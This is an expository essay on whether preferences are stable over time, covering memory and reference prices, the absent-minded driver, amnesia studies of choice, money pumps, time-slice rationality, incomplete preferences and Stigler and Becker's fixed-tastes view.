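In their own experiment, Forsgren and colleagues kept the range almost the same. They analysed data from 728 people, who first made 60 choices involving mostly low or mostly high amounts and then six choices that were the same for everyone. The theory predicts that people who had seen low amounts should take more risks in the last six. The low-amount group took the riskier option 45% of the time, compared with 44% for the high-amount group, and the data favoured no effect by about 12 to 1. A reviewer suggested that the effect might have lasted for only the first of the six choices, which is possible, but such a brief effect would rarely matter in everyday choices.

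The description of the choices mattered much more. Some participants saw the options described as gambles, and others saw them described as online jobs with a known chance of being paid. Among people new to such jobs, about 60% of choices were risky when the options were described as jobs, compared with fewer than 30% when they were described as gambles. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that the job description may have brought up older memories, but they also consider that people may have thought they could influence whether they were paid. The experiment is strong evidence that recent amounts don't have the predicted effect on this kind of choice, but it leaves open whether memories built up over years set people's standards.

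In a related economic model from *Memory, Attention, and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2020), seeing an option makes people recall similar past experiences, which together form a norm. People start from this norm when they value the option. If the option's price or quality is surprising compared with the norm, the surprise attracts their attention and can change their valuation considerably.

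Say a customer moves from a city where curry costs £12 to one where it costs £7. On her first visit, the price reminds her of £12 curries, so she notices how cheap it is and orders one. After a few months, she mostly recalls £7 curries, so the price no longer surprises her and she focuses more on the food. In a 2017 version of the paper, Bordalo and colleagues predict the general pattern that choices are unstable in a new setting because people judge it by old norms, but that repetition can adapt those norms and make choices stable, and sometimes rational.

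Practice can also produce stable choices in this way. Only the customer's idea of a normal price has changed, so she need not have discovered a preference or come to like curry more. Her choices may therefore be stable only until she moves again.

The main evidence is Simonsohn and Loewenstein's 2006 finding that households moving between American cities tended to pay rents closer to those in their old city than comparable locals did. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2019), in *Memory and Reference Prices*, show that their model can produce this result, but the rents don't show that memory of prices is responsible. A family from an expensive city may also pay more out of habit, because it has grown used to a certain kind of neighbourhood.

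### The driver who cannot count exits

In these models, memory affects how people value their options. It can also determine which plans they can carry out. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) shows this with a driver who sits in a bar planning his way home. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

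With a working memory, he would pass the first exit, take the second and get 4. Without one, he can't follow that plan, because he has to treat both exits alike. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. But he can also decide at random. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

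4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is highest when he continues at each exit with probability p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. His preferences over the three places are the same with or without memory, but forgetting lowers his expected payoff by 8/3. Being able to mark the first exit would be worth that much to him, and Piccione and Rubinstein have to assume that he can't.

Randomising can improve on every fixed plan only because the driver may face the same decision twice without knowing it. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to Isbell, who proved it in 1957. The result gives another reason why someone with definite preferences might vary her choices. Suppose a customer wants curry on exactly one of her two visits this week, but at the counter she can't tell whether she has already been. Any fixed rule gives her curry twice or not at all, while tossing a coin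 at each visit gives her exactly one curry half the time. Her receipts would look like noise or indifference, though she is neither careless nor indifferent. She also couldn't follow a policy that refers to options she has already turned down.

Theorists disagree about what the driver should do when he reaches an exit. He planned to continue with probability 2/3, so he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time. He therefore seems to have a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6, of being at the first. If he now chooses a new p for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

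0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. He wants to abandon his plan, although his tastes are the same and he always knew that he would reach an exit.

The calculation assumes that by changing his mind now he also changes what he does at the other exit. Suppose instead that he controls only the present decision and expects to follow his plan at the other exit. If he exits now, he expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives him 1 if this is the second exit and an expected (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2 if it is the first. His expected payoff from continuing is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6, the same as from exiting, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves show that the best plan is consistent if we treat the driver at each exit as a separate decision maker.

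Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein replied to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that they had aimed to expose problems in the usual model of imperfect recall. The narrower reading of the driver's choice seems more natural, since he is at only one exit and can turn only there. On either reading, everyone accepts that 4/3 is the highest payoff he can expect when he plans in the bar.

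### Choosing without remembering

People with amnesia can help show which effects of past choices depend on memory. *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues, 2001) reports a study of 12 patients who had great difficulty forming new memories and 12 other adults of similar age. Participants ranked 15 art prints, chose between two pairs of them and then ranked them all again. In the second ranking, the gap between the chosen and rejected pairs had grown by 2.33 places for the patients and 1.98 for the others.

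When patients correctly recognised a print from the choice, they knew whether they had taken or rejected it 44% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 91% for the other participants. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that a choice can change what people like even if they forget making it. However, their design is open to the free-choice artefact, which would probably have spread the rankings even if choosing had no effect on preferences.

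*Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test with holiday destinations. To control for the artefact, it had participants make some of their choices only after both ratings. The participants were twelve patients with a milder memory impairment and a matched comparison group. In both groups, choosing before the second rating produced extra spreading only for choices that participants remembered. For choices the patients had forgotten, the evidence favoured no effect by 4.4 to 1.

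This undermines the earlier conclusion but isn't decisive. The patients correctly identified only 27% of their choices, when guessing would have given 25%, so many "remembered" choices may have been lucky guesses. However, the result also held under a stricter criterion, which counted a choice as remembered only if the participant reported remembering it. Still, the researchers could not control which choices people remembered, and remembered choices may differ from forgotten ones in other ways.

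Chammat and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their present values consistent with the actions they remember. If they are right, a person's preferences change when she rates the options again and recalls what she chose, rather than when she chooses. Remembering the choice would give her a reason to stand by it that she would lack if she had forgotten it.

Damage to the hippocampus also seems to make choices less consistent. In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between pairs of chocolate bars, then counted the sets of three bars in which a person's choices were circular, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone who chose at random would do this in 25% of sets.

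| Group | People | Circular sets |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy with hippocampal damage | 31 | 6.07% |
| Epilepsy affecting other areas | 30 | 3.37% |
| Healthy | 30 | 2.75% |

The patients with hippocampal damage had no comparable difficulty in judging which of two numbers was larger. Among the 16 whose brain scans were available, those with more damage tended to choose less consistently. A longer gap between related choices made circular choices more common in all the groups to a similar extent. If the healthy participants had been more consistent only because they remembered their earlier answers, the gap should have affected the groups differently. Enkavi and colleagues conclude that the patients had trouble using older memories to work out how much they would enjoy each bar. They acknowledge that comparing numbers was much easier, so the patients might just have struggled with harder decisions.

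*The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* (Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues, 2019) reports a smaller experiment with a better-matched comparison, in six patients with amnesia and 14 healthy people. The patients were about as fast and accurate as the healthy people at judging whether a cloud of flickering dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow. But they took almost twice as long to choose between familiar foods, and their choices agreed less closely with the values they had given the foods beforehand.

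The patients still tended to take the food they had valued more highly, so they hadn't lost their preferences. In the drift diffusion model, a chooser collects evidence before deciding. When people judge the dots, that evidence is on the screen, but when they choose food, they may have to build it from memories and imagined meals. If so, some of the noise in ordinary choices may come from what happens to come to mind. Bakkour and colleagues studied only six patients and could not identify which process had failed, but their result fits well with that of Enkavi and colleagues.

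### Is any choice ever repeated?

Healthy people do remember earlier choices, which leads to a more basic problem. If the past is part of what a person chooses, she may never face the same choice twice:

1. An outcome includes the whole history that led to it.
2. A person's history is longer each time she chooses.
3. Therefore, no outcome open to her today was open to her before.
4. Therefore, every menu is new.

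Decision theorists have no technical objection to putting history into outcomes. Piccione and Rubinstein assign utilities to complete sequences of events, so their model would allow two routes to the same motel to have different values. But if preferences can depend on the whole history, calling them stable no longer rules out any pattern of choices. When someone chooses between soup and curry at twenty lunches, only two of the roughly one million possible records fit a fixed strict ordering of the two dishes. If she ranks whole histories instead, every record fits, because some fixed ordering puts it first. Knowing that her preferences were stable would then not help anyone predict her twenty-first lunch.

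The philosopher John Broome rejects the first premise. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he argues that we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. This gives a sensible answer for Erna, the polite guest who declines the last apple but would take it if there were also an orange. She has a reason to treat taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of two as different outcomes, because only the first is rude.

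Suppose a diner has had soup ten days in a row and orders curry on the eleventh. She is bored with soup and would enjoy another bowl much less than the first. That justifies preferring a first bowl to an eleventh, so the two are different outcomes for her, and ordering curry does not contradict her earlier choices. She can still face the same choice twice, because her boredom wears off. Soup after a month without any may be much the same outcome for her each time.

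The other diner remembers the ten soups just as clearly, but she would enjoy the eleventh as much as the first. The eleventh would be just as good for her health, and she doesn't care about variety. Her memory gives her no reason to prefer either bowl to the other, so by Broome's principle she faces the same choice as before but has chosen differently. The change needs some other explanation, such as noise, a new belief about curry or a change in taste.

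The two diners have identical receipts, but an observer could tell them apart by letting each choose whether to receive ten prepaid soups on consecutive days or spread over two months. The bored diner should be willing to pay a little extra to spread them out, while the other should not, unless she has another reason to care about the dates.

This test shows whether history matters to a diner, but not whether it should. Suppose a third customer orders soup on the eleventh day only to keep her streak going. She would pay to avoid breaking the streak, but people may disagree about whether a streak justifies a preference. Applying Broome's principle requires deciding which preferences are reasonable, and many economists would rather not do that.

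Economists could instead treat two outcomes as different whenever the person prefers one to the other. This takes the customer's streak of soups into account, but it makes reversals too easy to explain away. If the only evidence that her eleventh soup differs from her first is that she stopped ordering soup, the difference cannot also explain why she stopped. Economists would need separate evidence that she cares about the difference, such as how much she would pay to spread out her soups.

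The effect of a remembered price is harder to classify than boredom. A customer who used to pay £12 for curry may be delighted to pay £7, then stop ordering it once £7 seems normal. The food and the £7 price haven't changed, which suggests that she has reversed her choice. But if she partly enjoyed getting a bargain, she has lost that pleasure, and paying £7 for curry is no longer quite the same outcome.

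## Does rationality require stable preferences?

A customer might prefer curry to soup in the morning and soup to curry at noon, even though the dishes and prices are the same and she remembers nothing relevant to the choice. Her preference has changed, but she has not necessarily made a mistake. The best-known argument for calling the change a mistake is that it could leave her worse off.

### Paying twice to end where she began

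At eleven o'clock she has a voucher for soup but wants curry, so she pays a colleague £1 to swap. By noon she wants soup again and pays £1 to swap back. She has the voucher she started with and is £2 poorer. The argument runs as follows:

1. At eleven, she would pay £1 to have curry instead of soup.
2. At noon, she would pay £1 to have soup instead of curry.
3. If she acts on her preferences both times, she ends up with soup and £2 less.
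4. At both times, she would rather have soup and keep the £2.
5. Preferences are irrational if they lead someone to an outcome that she likes less, at every time, than another she could have had.
6. Therefore, it is irrational for her preferences to change in this way.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a money pump. In the classic version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a dollar for each improvement. He starts with C and $100, trades for B, then A, then C again, and ends with C and $97. His preferences stay the same throughout, so stability doesn't protect anyone from a money pump. Alex loses money because his preferences are circular, whereas the customer has one sensible ranking at eleven and a different one at noon.

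It matters whether she could foresee the change. If her doctor phones at half past eleven to warn her off chilli, she loses £2, but it would be unfair to blame her for not knowing at eleven what the doctor would say. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore requires that the agent lose even when she knows in advance what decisions she will face.

If she does know, and also knows what she will want at noon, she can easily avoid the loss by keeping her voucher at eleven. She will end up with soup whether or not she swaps then, so the first swap would only cost her money.

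The economist Robert Strotz studied this kind of planning in 1955. He distinguished people who don't notice that their preferences will change from those who bind themselves in advance and those who choose the best plan they will actually follow. In a 1976 paper on changing tastes, Peter Hammond illustrated the problem with a potential drug addict. A milder case is a customer who is offered a free slice of cake and knows that one slice will make her want cake every day. This is how she values the outcomes beforehand:

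| Outcome | Value to her now |
|---|---|
| One slice, then no more | 10 |
| No cake | 8 |
| Cake every day | 2 |

A naive chooser takes one slice, aiming for the 10, but then eats more and ends up with the 2. A sophisticated chooser realises that she won't stop at one slice, so she declines and gets the 8. She could get the 10 if she could bind herself, perhaps by asking the cook to refuse her a second slice. A resolute chooser would get it without the cook's help, by deciding to have one slice and sticking to her decision.

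Foreseeing a change in her preferences does not always protect the customer from losing money. Suppose the owner will keep only one dish next year, curry or soup, and every £10 donated to a dish raises its chance of being kept by ten percentage points. In January the customer loves curry, and a ten-point increase in its chance is worth £15 to her. She knows that by June she will feel the same way about soup. Donating to curry in January leaves her £5 better off by her January preferences, whatever she does in June. Donating to soup in June likewise leaves her £5 better off by her June preferences. So she donates twice, the donations cancel out and she loses £20, although at both dates she would have preferred making neither donation to making both. Derek Parfit described a similar conflict in a young Russian nobleman who expects to lose his political ideals.

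Two strangers, one who loves curry and one who loves soup, could waste £20 in the same way without either being irrational. The money pump argument therefore needs a further reason why one person's preferences at different times must meet a standard that two strangers' preferences don't have to meet.

### Changes that a learner cannot foresee

Some reversals are clearly reasonable. A customer who pays £1 to try the curry and another £1 to go back to soup has spent £2 on information, much like Alice, the commuter who tried an Uber.

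Learning also obeys a rule that other changes need not obey. Let X be the unknown chance that curry pleases her, m her estimate of X today, and M her estimate after she has seen some new evidence e. If she updates by Bayes' rule, then

M = E[X | e], and so

E[M] = Σ P(e) × E[X | e] = E[X] = m,

where the sum runs over everything she might observe. Her present estimate is the average of the estimates she expects to hold later.

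For example, suppose she began with a uniform prior and has had three good curries and one bad one, so her estimate is 4/6, or 2/3. If the next curry is good, her estimate will rise to 5/7, and if it is bad, it will fall to 4/7. She gives these outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the average is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3.

She can predict that her estimate will probably rise, because a good curry is more likely than a bad one. But a good curry would raise it by only 1/21, while a bad one would lower it by 2/21, so she expects no change on average.

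Suppose she estimates curry at 50% but expects her estimate to average 80% by June. If she thinks the evidence will justify that rise, she should raise her estimate today. Otherwise, she expects the rise to come from something besides learning, such as forgetting, wishful thinking or advertising. This rule covers only her beliefs about a fixed quantity, so she can expect her tastes to change and make her like curry more by June without being inconsistent.

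The rule also applies only to the customer's own expectations. A cook who knows that the curry pleases her 60% of the time can expect her estimate to rise from 50%. The customer herself can still foresee a change in her choices. If she is shortsighted, she gives up curry once the bad plates outnumber the good. She is certain to order curry on her first visit, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that it will disappoint her and she will order soup tomorrow. Her probability of ordering curry therefore falls from 100% today to 50% tomorrow, while her expected estimate stays at 50%. An observer cannot conclude that people are failing to learn properly just because they choose an option less and less often.

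### Trusting a future opinion

Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger rule in 1984, known as the reflection principle. If P₀ is a person's probability now and P₁ her probability later, then for any claim A,

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

A person's probability for A, conditional on her later giving A a probability of r, should be r. Averaging over all values of r, her current probability for A should equal the expected value of her later probability, which is the rule about expected estimates applied to the probability of A.

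Someone who violates the principle can lose money for certain. Suppose a customer is 50% confident on Monday that Friday's curry will be good, and knows that by Thursday she will be 80% confident without having learned anything. On Monday she sells a ticket that pays £10 if the curry is good, for £5, which she considers a fair price. On Thursday she buys it back for £8. She has lost £3 whether or not the curry is good. This is called a Dutch book, and it is the equivalent of a money pump for beliefs. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden thinks such cases provide a powerful argument for the principle, but he still rejects the principle.

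Forgetting is a good counterexample to the reflection principle, as William Talbott pointed out in 1991. A customer who has just eaten soup is certain that she had soup today. In a year she will have forgotten this lunch and remember only that she used to have soup on 70% of days, so she will be 70% confident that she had soup on this one. The principle implies that she should be only 70% confident now. David Christensen's example involved a drug that gives people false confidence. Someone who knows that the drug will make her sure she can fly should not start believing that before she takes it.

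The forgetful customer can also be exploited. She would pay £10 today for a ticket that pays £10 if she had soup today, then sell it for £7 in a year, when she has forgotten what she ate. But she is right to be certain now and to rely on her habits later, so her sure loss of £3 does not prove that she was irrational at either time. A sure loss is even weaker proof of irrationality when tastes change, because no evidence favours the earlier taste or the later one.

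Hedden would replace the reflection principle with a rule to defer to people you consider experts. Your future self is often an expert on your life, because she will have seen more of it, but you should trust her only for the reasons you would trust anyone else. If she has forgotten things or been drugged, you should trust her less.

### Does a past decision bind?

Hedden claims more broadly that rationality concerns a person at a single moment, or a "time-slice" of her. What you should believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed earlier, and your beliefs about your own past and future opinions play the same role as your beliefs about other people's opinions. The past can still matter by affecting your present state of mind, for instance if you remember a bad meal. Moss (2015) defends a similar view in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*.

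One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a traveller in New York and creates two exact copies of her, in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the traveller. But to work out what the copy in Los Angeles should believe, we only need to know her evidence. Hedden infers that rules of rational belief shouldn't depend on personal identity.

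An obvious objection is that this is too lenient on fickle people. Hedden imagines a physicist, Frank, who switches to a new interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. It seems reasonable for physicists at a conference to each hold a different view, so Frank appears to violate a rule that applies to one person's beliefs over time but not to the beliefs of different people. Hedden replies that the physicists at the conference may disagree because they have different evidence. Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so his beliefs should too, and any two physicists with the same evidence should also have the same beliefs.

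This reply depends on the claim that a body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs, which some philosophers deny. It is also harder to extend to preferences, because Hedden's paper deals only with belief, and nothing seems to determine how much a person should like curry in the way that evidence determines what she should believe. If time-slices are all that matter for preferences too, a diner who has a sensible ranking at eleven and the opposite ranking at noon is not irrational.

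A defender of the time-slice view can also challenge the money pump argument. At eleven, the customer can decide whether to make the first swap, but not yet whether to make the second at noon. If rationality applies only to what she can decide now, she never chose between two swaps and none, so she cannot have chosen badly between them.

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that this leaves out people's need to plan. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that we make plans because we have limited time to think and need to coordinate our actions with other people's and with our own later ones. A customer who decides on Monday to meet a friend for curry on Thursday can stop thinking about it, and the friend can rely on her. She would lose both benefits if she reopened the question every hour. He concludes that we should normally stand by a decision unless we have a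 good reason to reconsider. In later work on temptation, he also asks whether the person will be glad afterwards that she stuck to her plan.

Much of this is compatible with the time-slice view. The customer knows that her friend is waiting and that thinking about lunch takes time, and these are reasons she has on Thursday. Bratman accepts that deciding to do something doesn't automatically create a new reason to do it, since otherwise anyone could justify a foolish act by first deciding on it. But he argues that someone who wants to govern her own life over time has reason to keep her plans reasonably stable.

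*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) gives norms across time a smaller role. It argues, against Hedden, that we need at least one such norm, which requires us to fill in the details of partial plans. Suppose the customer and her friend agree to have lunch sometime this week. It is fine if she has not chosen a day on Monday or Tuesday. If she lets the whole week pass without choosing, she has failed at something, but it is hard to say when. Perhaps she failed only on Friday, the last chance, but by then her friend may have had other plans.

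### Preferences with gaps

The dispute is sharpest when a person's present reasons don't settle what she should do. Suppose a customer cares about health and taste but has no way to weigh one against the other. She prefers one lunch to another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in one.

| Lunch | Health | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| Curry with bread (A) | 1 | 8 |
| Curry without bread (A−) | 1 | 7 |
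| Soup (B) | 6 | 3 |

Suppose someone prefers option A to option A− but does not rank option B against either. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning that she leaves some pairs of options unranked and does not consider them equally good.

A gap in preferences differs from a tie because a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but may not close a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. A seventh day at the beach would improve the holiday without making it better than the course.

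Repeated choices can hide this difference. The customer might sometimes choose A over B and sometimes B over A, and do the same with A− and B, while always choosing A over A−. Ties can't explain that pattern, so she would fail Dohmen and Gerasimou's test for a fixed ranking with ties, even though her preferences had never changed.

Gaps also create a money pump. The customer starts with A. Someone offers her B for it, and she might accept because she doesn't prefer A to B. Then someone offers her A− for B, and she might accept again. She has lost her bread and gained nothing. The philosopher John Broome finds the same pattern in the story of Abraham, who must choose between obeying God and saving his son Isaac. If neither option is better, Abraham may reasonably set out to sacrifice Isaac and then reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But by then he has damaged his son's trust,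 so it would have been better never to set out.

This pump is weaker than the one used on Alex, because Alex preferred each trade to refusing it, while the customer's preferences allowed both swaps without requiring either. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley describes a policy that protects her: if she has turned down an option, she never takes anything she likes less than it. Having given up A, she refuses A− and keeps B. Thornley is arguing against the claim that capable artificial agents must end up with complete preferences, but the policy also works for people.

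Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against her preferences. Suppose she has turned down A and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because she prefers A to Y, which leaves her with Z. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then she would prefer A to both, and someone who looked ahead would never have given up A to reach that choice. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices.

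The policy makes her choices depend on the past. If she gave up A to reach the choice between B and A−, she has to take B. Another customer with the same preferences who was only ever offered B and A− may take either.

Bratman can easily explain why she should keep to B, since going back would make her first decision pointless. Why she should is less clear on the time-slice view. She can no longer have A, and the fact that she once could doesn't make B or A− any better or worse. Her memory of A is part of her present state of mind, so on this view it can affect what she should do, but the view still needs an explanation of why that memory is a reason to refuse A−. One answer is that she doesn't want to have wasted the bread. But if she has that desire, A− after giving up A may be a worse outcome for her than A− on its own, in which case there is no longer a gap to worry about.

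### Does the policy fill the gaps?

If following the policy always closed the gaps, repeated choice would gradually turn incomplete preferences into a complete ordering. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences at least give an agent a reason to complete them. They model such an agent as a committee of two people, who share a pizza and trade it only if both of them like the new topping better. These are the values they give to three of the toppings:

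| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. If they can't trade mushroom directly for pepperoni, they are stuck with mushroom. They could do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

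For example, suppose they expect 100 offers of anchovy for mushroom and 200 offers of pepperoni for anchovy. John agrees to accept all of the first kind, and David agrees to accept each of the second kind with probability one half. On average, they gain and lose 100 anchovy pizzas, so they end up replacing 100 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, and each gains 100 points. By giving up vetoes, they have adopted a more complete ranking, in which pepperoni ranks above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only an agent with complete preferences, or with gaps that behave like ties, has no reason to change in this way.

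They acknowledge that, oddly, the committee in their model looks ahead when it makes the agreement but not when it trades. At the lunch counter, a customer who swaps only for something she strictly prefers would refuse to trade A− for B, even if she knew she could then trade B for A. She would go without the bread because she failed to plan, and she could get it by planning, without ranking soup against curry.

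Sami Petersen develops this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He proposes a rule that compares whole plans. The agent first rules out any plan worse than another still open to her, then any that was worse than another at an earlier stage. She may pick freely among the rest. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule and knows what choices are coming never ends up with an outcome worse than another she could have reached. This holds for naive and sophisticated choosers, and almost by definition for resolute ones. With some restrictions, the result extends to agents who are uncertain about what will happen.

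Whether the rule fills gaps depends on what the agent foresees:

- If she knows what choices may come, Petersen argues that it doesn't. He compares her to a mule that cannot rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay. We can now predict where the mule will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay.
- If unexpected choices arise but involve only options she already had in view, her choice among the plans that were acceptable at the start remains free.
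- If unexpected options appear, some gaps may close in practice. Suppose she gives up A for B, thinking that this is the end of the matter, and somebody then offers her A−. She now has to keep B, although she doesn't prefer it.

Petersen shows that this last effect has a limit. Suppose the person choosing lunch can rank any two lunches of the same kind, such as two curries, but can't rank lunches of different kinds, such as a curry and a soup. However many surprises she meets, she never has to favour the best lunch of one kind over the best of another.

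In a discussion below Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if she had complete preferences, so the rule merely completes her preferences all at once. He thought that what she does matters more than what she might have been free to do.

Petersen replied that the agent's choices don't reveal a complete ordering. Suppose she takes soup when she could have had curry with bread. She doesn't strictly prefer soup, because she might take the curry if she faced the choice afresh. She isn't indifferent either, because she might still take the curry if the soup came with a free roll. An observer who assumed she had a complete ordering could explain her first choice but would mispredict the others.

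I think Petersen is right about the preferences and Wentworth is right about the behaviour that follows a choice of plan. An observer learns little by fitting a complete ordering to a single sequence of choices, because any such sequence fits some ordering of whole histories. To find out whether a gap in the agent's preferences has closed, the observer would need to know what the agent would do if she started again.

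### Picking and committing

A person who can't rank two options still has to take one. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing an option for a reason from picking one without a reason to favour it over the others. A shopper who wants soup from a shelf of identical tins has a reason to take a tin but no reason to prefer any particular one. She picks one, because it would be silly to wait for a reason to prefer it.

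Picking the left-hand of two identical tins today gives a shopper no reason to pick it tomorrow, and she loses nothing by varying her choice. The same is true when she picks between soup and curry at separate lunches. But if she can trade one meal for the other before eating, she needs to remember what she has given up. Otherwise, through trades that each seem harmless, she could go from soup with bread to curry, and then to soup without bread.

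Ruth Chang thinks people can do more than pick. In her view, two options may be "on a par", which means they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. In such a hard choice, a person can commit herself to one option, which gives her a new reason to favour it. If a customer commits herself to eating for her health, soup becomes the better lunch for her, and she has a reason to choose it again tomorrow. She would not have that reason if she had only picked the soup.

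This would explain how stable choices can come from a decision rather than from an existing preference or an accident of what someone tried first. It raises the worry that people could create reasons for anything they liked, but Chang allows commitments to do this only when the other reasons have run out. A harder problem arises if the customer changes her mind on Wednesday. If she can drop the commitment whenever she likes, it does little to keep her choices stable. If she can't, we are back to asking why a decision made on Monday should bind her on Wednesday.

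### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices that can change what a person cares about, such as whether to have a child. Before having one, a person may be unable to know what being a parent would be like for her. She can't simply work out which option is best by her own standards, because she doesn't know how to value one of the outcomes and her standards may depend on what she chooses. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

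Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic about calculation. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person should take a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves value an outcome. Suppose a customer is offered a job as the cook at the counter. She likes her evenings free and doesn't much want to cook for a living, but she expects the job would change her. For simplicity, this example leaves out her past selves.

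| Choice | Value to her now | Value to the person she would become |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the office | 8 | 7 |
| Become the cook | 4 | 9 |

If her present self has weight w and her future self has weight 1 − w, staying is worth 8w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + w, and becoming the cook is worth 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w. The two are equal when w is one third, so she should stay if w is higher and become the cook if it is lower.

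The calculation assumes that an 8 now means the same as an 8 later. Comparing the two is much like comparing how strongly two different people want something, which many economists doubt we can do. She also needs a reason for choosing one weight over another. If she favours her present self, she may refuse changes that she would later be very glad of. But if she gives most of the weight to her future self, the rule could recommend a pill that makes her adore plain boiled rice. To reject the pill and still consider the job, she has to give less weight to some future selves than to others, perhaps because of how they would have acquired their tastes.

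## Can preferences be modelled as a fixed function?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker would give the office worker who might become a cook a single utility function, even though she seems to need one for her present self and another for the cook. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. They wanted economists to explain changes in a person's behaviour by looking for changes in prices or incomes, including the hidden price of getting enjoyment out of a purchase.

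### One function and a growing stock

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they really want, such as the appreciation of music. Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth £10 and an hour of listening gives her 2 units of appreciation, so each unit costs her £5. Her skill grows as she listens, and once an hour gives her 5 units, each costs £2. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, although her utility function is the same as before.

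When the price per unit falls, a listener spends more time on music only if her demand is elastic, meaning that a lower price leads her to spend more in total. At £5 a unit, a listener who wants 10 units spends five hours on music. At £2, she spends ten hours if she now wants 50 units, but only four if she wants 20. Past use of heroin has the opposite effect, because it lowers the euphoria a dose produces. If a dose used to give 10 units of euphoria and now gives 4, a user who cuts down from 10 units to 8 needs two doses instead of one. She takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though her tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker infer that a tax should have little effect on addicts' use of a harmful good, and a larger effect on their use of something like music.

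They also explain some habits by the cost of looking around. A customer who searches for a good lunch deal every r lunches keeps her total costs lowest when

r = √(2C/(δp)),

where C is the cost of a search, p is the price she finds, and δ is the proportion by which her deal gets worse with each lunch. If a search takes £4 worth of time, lunch costs £8 and δ is 1%, then r is 10. She eats at the same counter ten times in a row without becoming any fonder of it.

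These explanations are useful because they rule some things out. But purchase records don't show a person's stock of euphoria, so a theorist has a lot of freedom to choose one that fits. Heroin also acts on the brain, and it would be surprising if it changed what a dose produces but never what the user cares about. Stigler and Becker wanted others to judge their hypothesis of stable tastes by its results, and did not claim to have proved it. They called it trivial, in the sense that it only tells economists to apply their usual reasoning as widely as possible. They knew of no important behaviour that anyone had explained better by assuming unstable tastes. That is a good reason to look for explanations based on prices first, but it is only weak evidence that tastes never change.

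### A function that fits every record

Any record of twenty lunches fits some fixed ranking of whole histories. For example, a function could assign 1 to every history that matches the customer's record so far and 0 to every other history. On each visit, the dish she chose led to a history that scored 1, and the other dish would have led to a history that scored 0, so she maximised this function every time.

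The claim that she maximises a fixed function therefore rules something out only if the theorist limits in advance which features of the past the function can depend on. This table shows how many records of soup and curry choices are possible under different limits, if she follows her rule without noise or ties.

| Her choice can depend on | Possible records of twenty lunches |
|---|---|
| the menu | 2 |
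| the menu and the last dish | 6 |
| the menu and the last two dishes | 26 |
| the menu and all earlier dishes | 1,048,576 |

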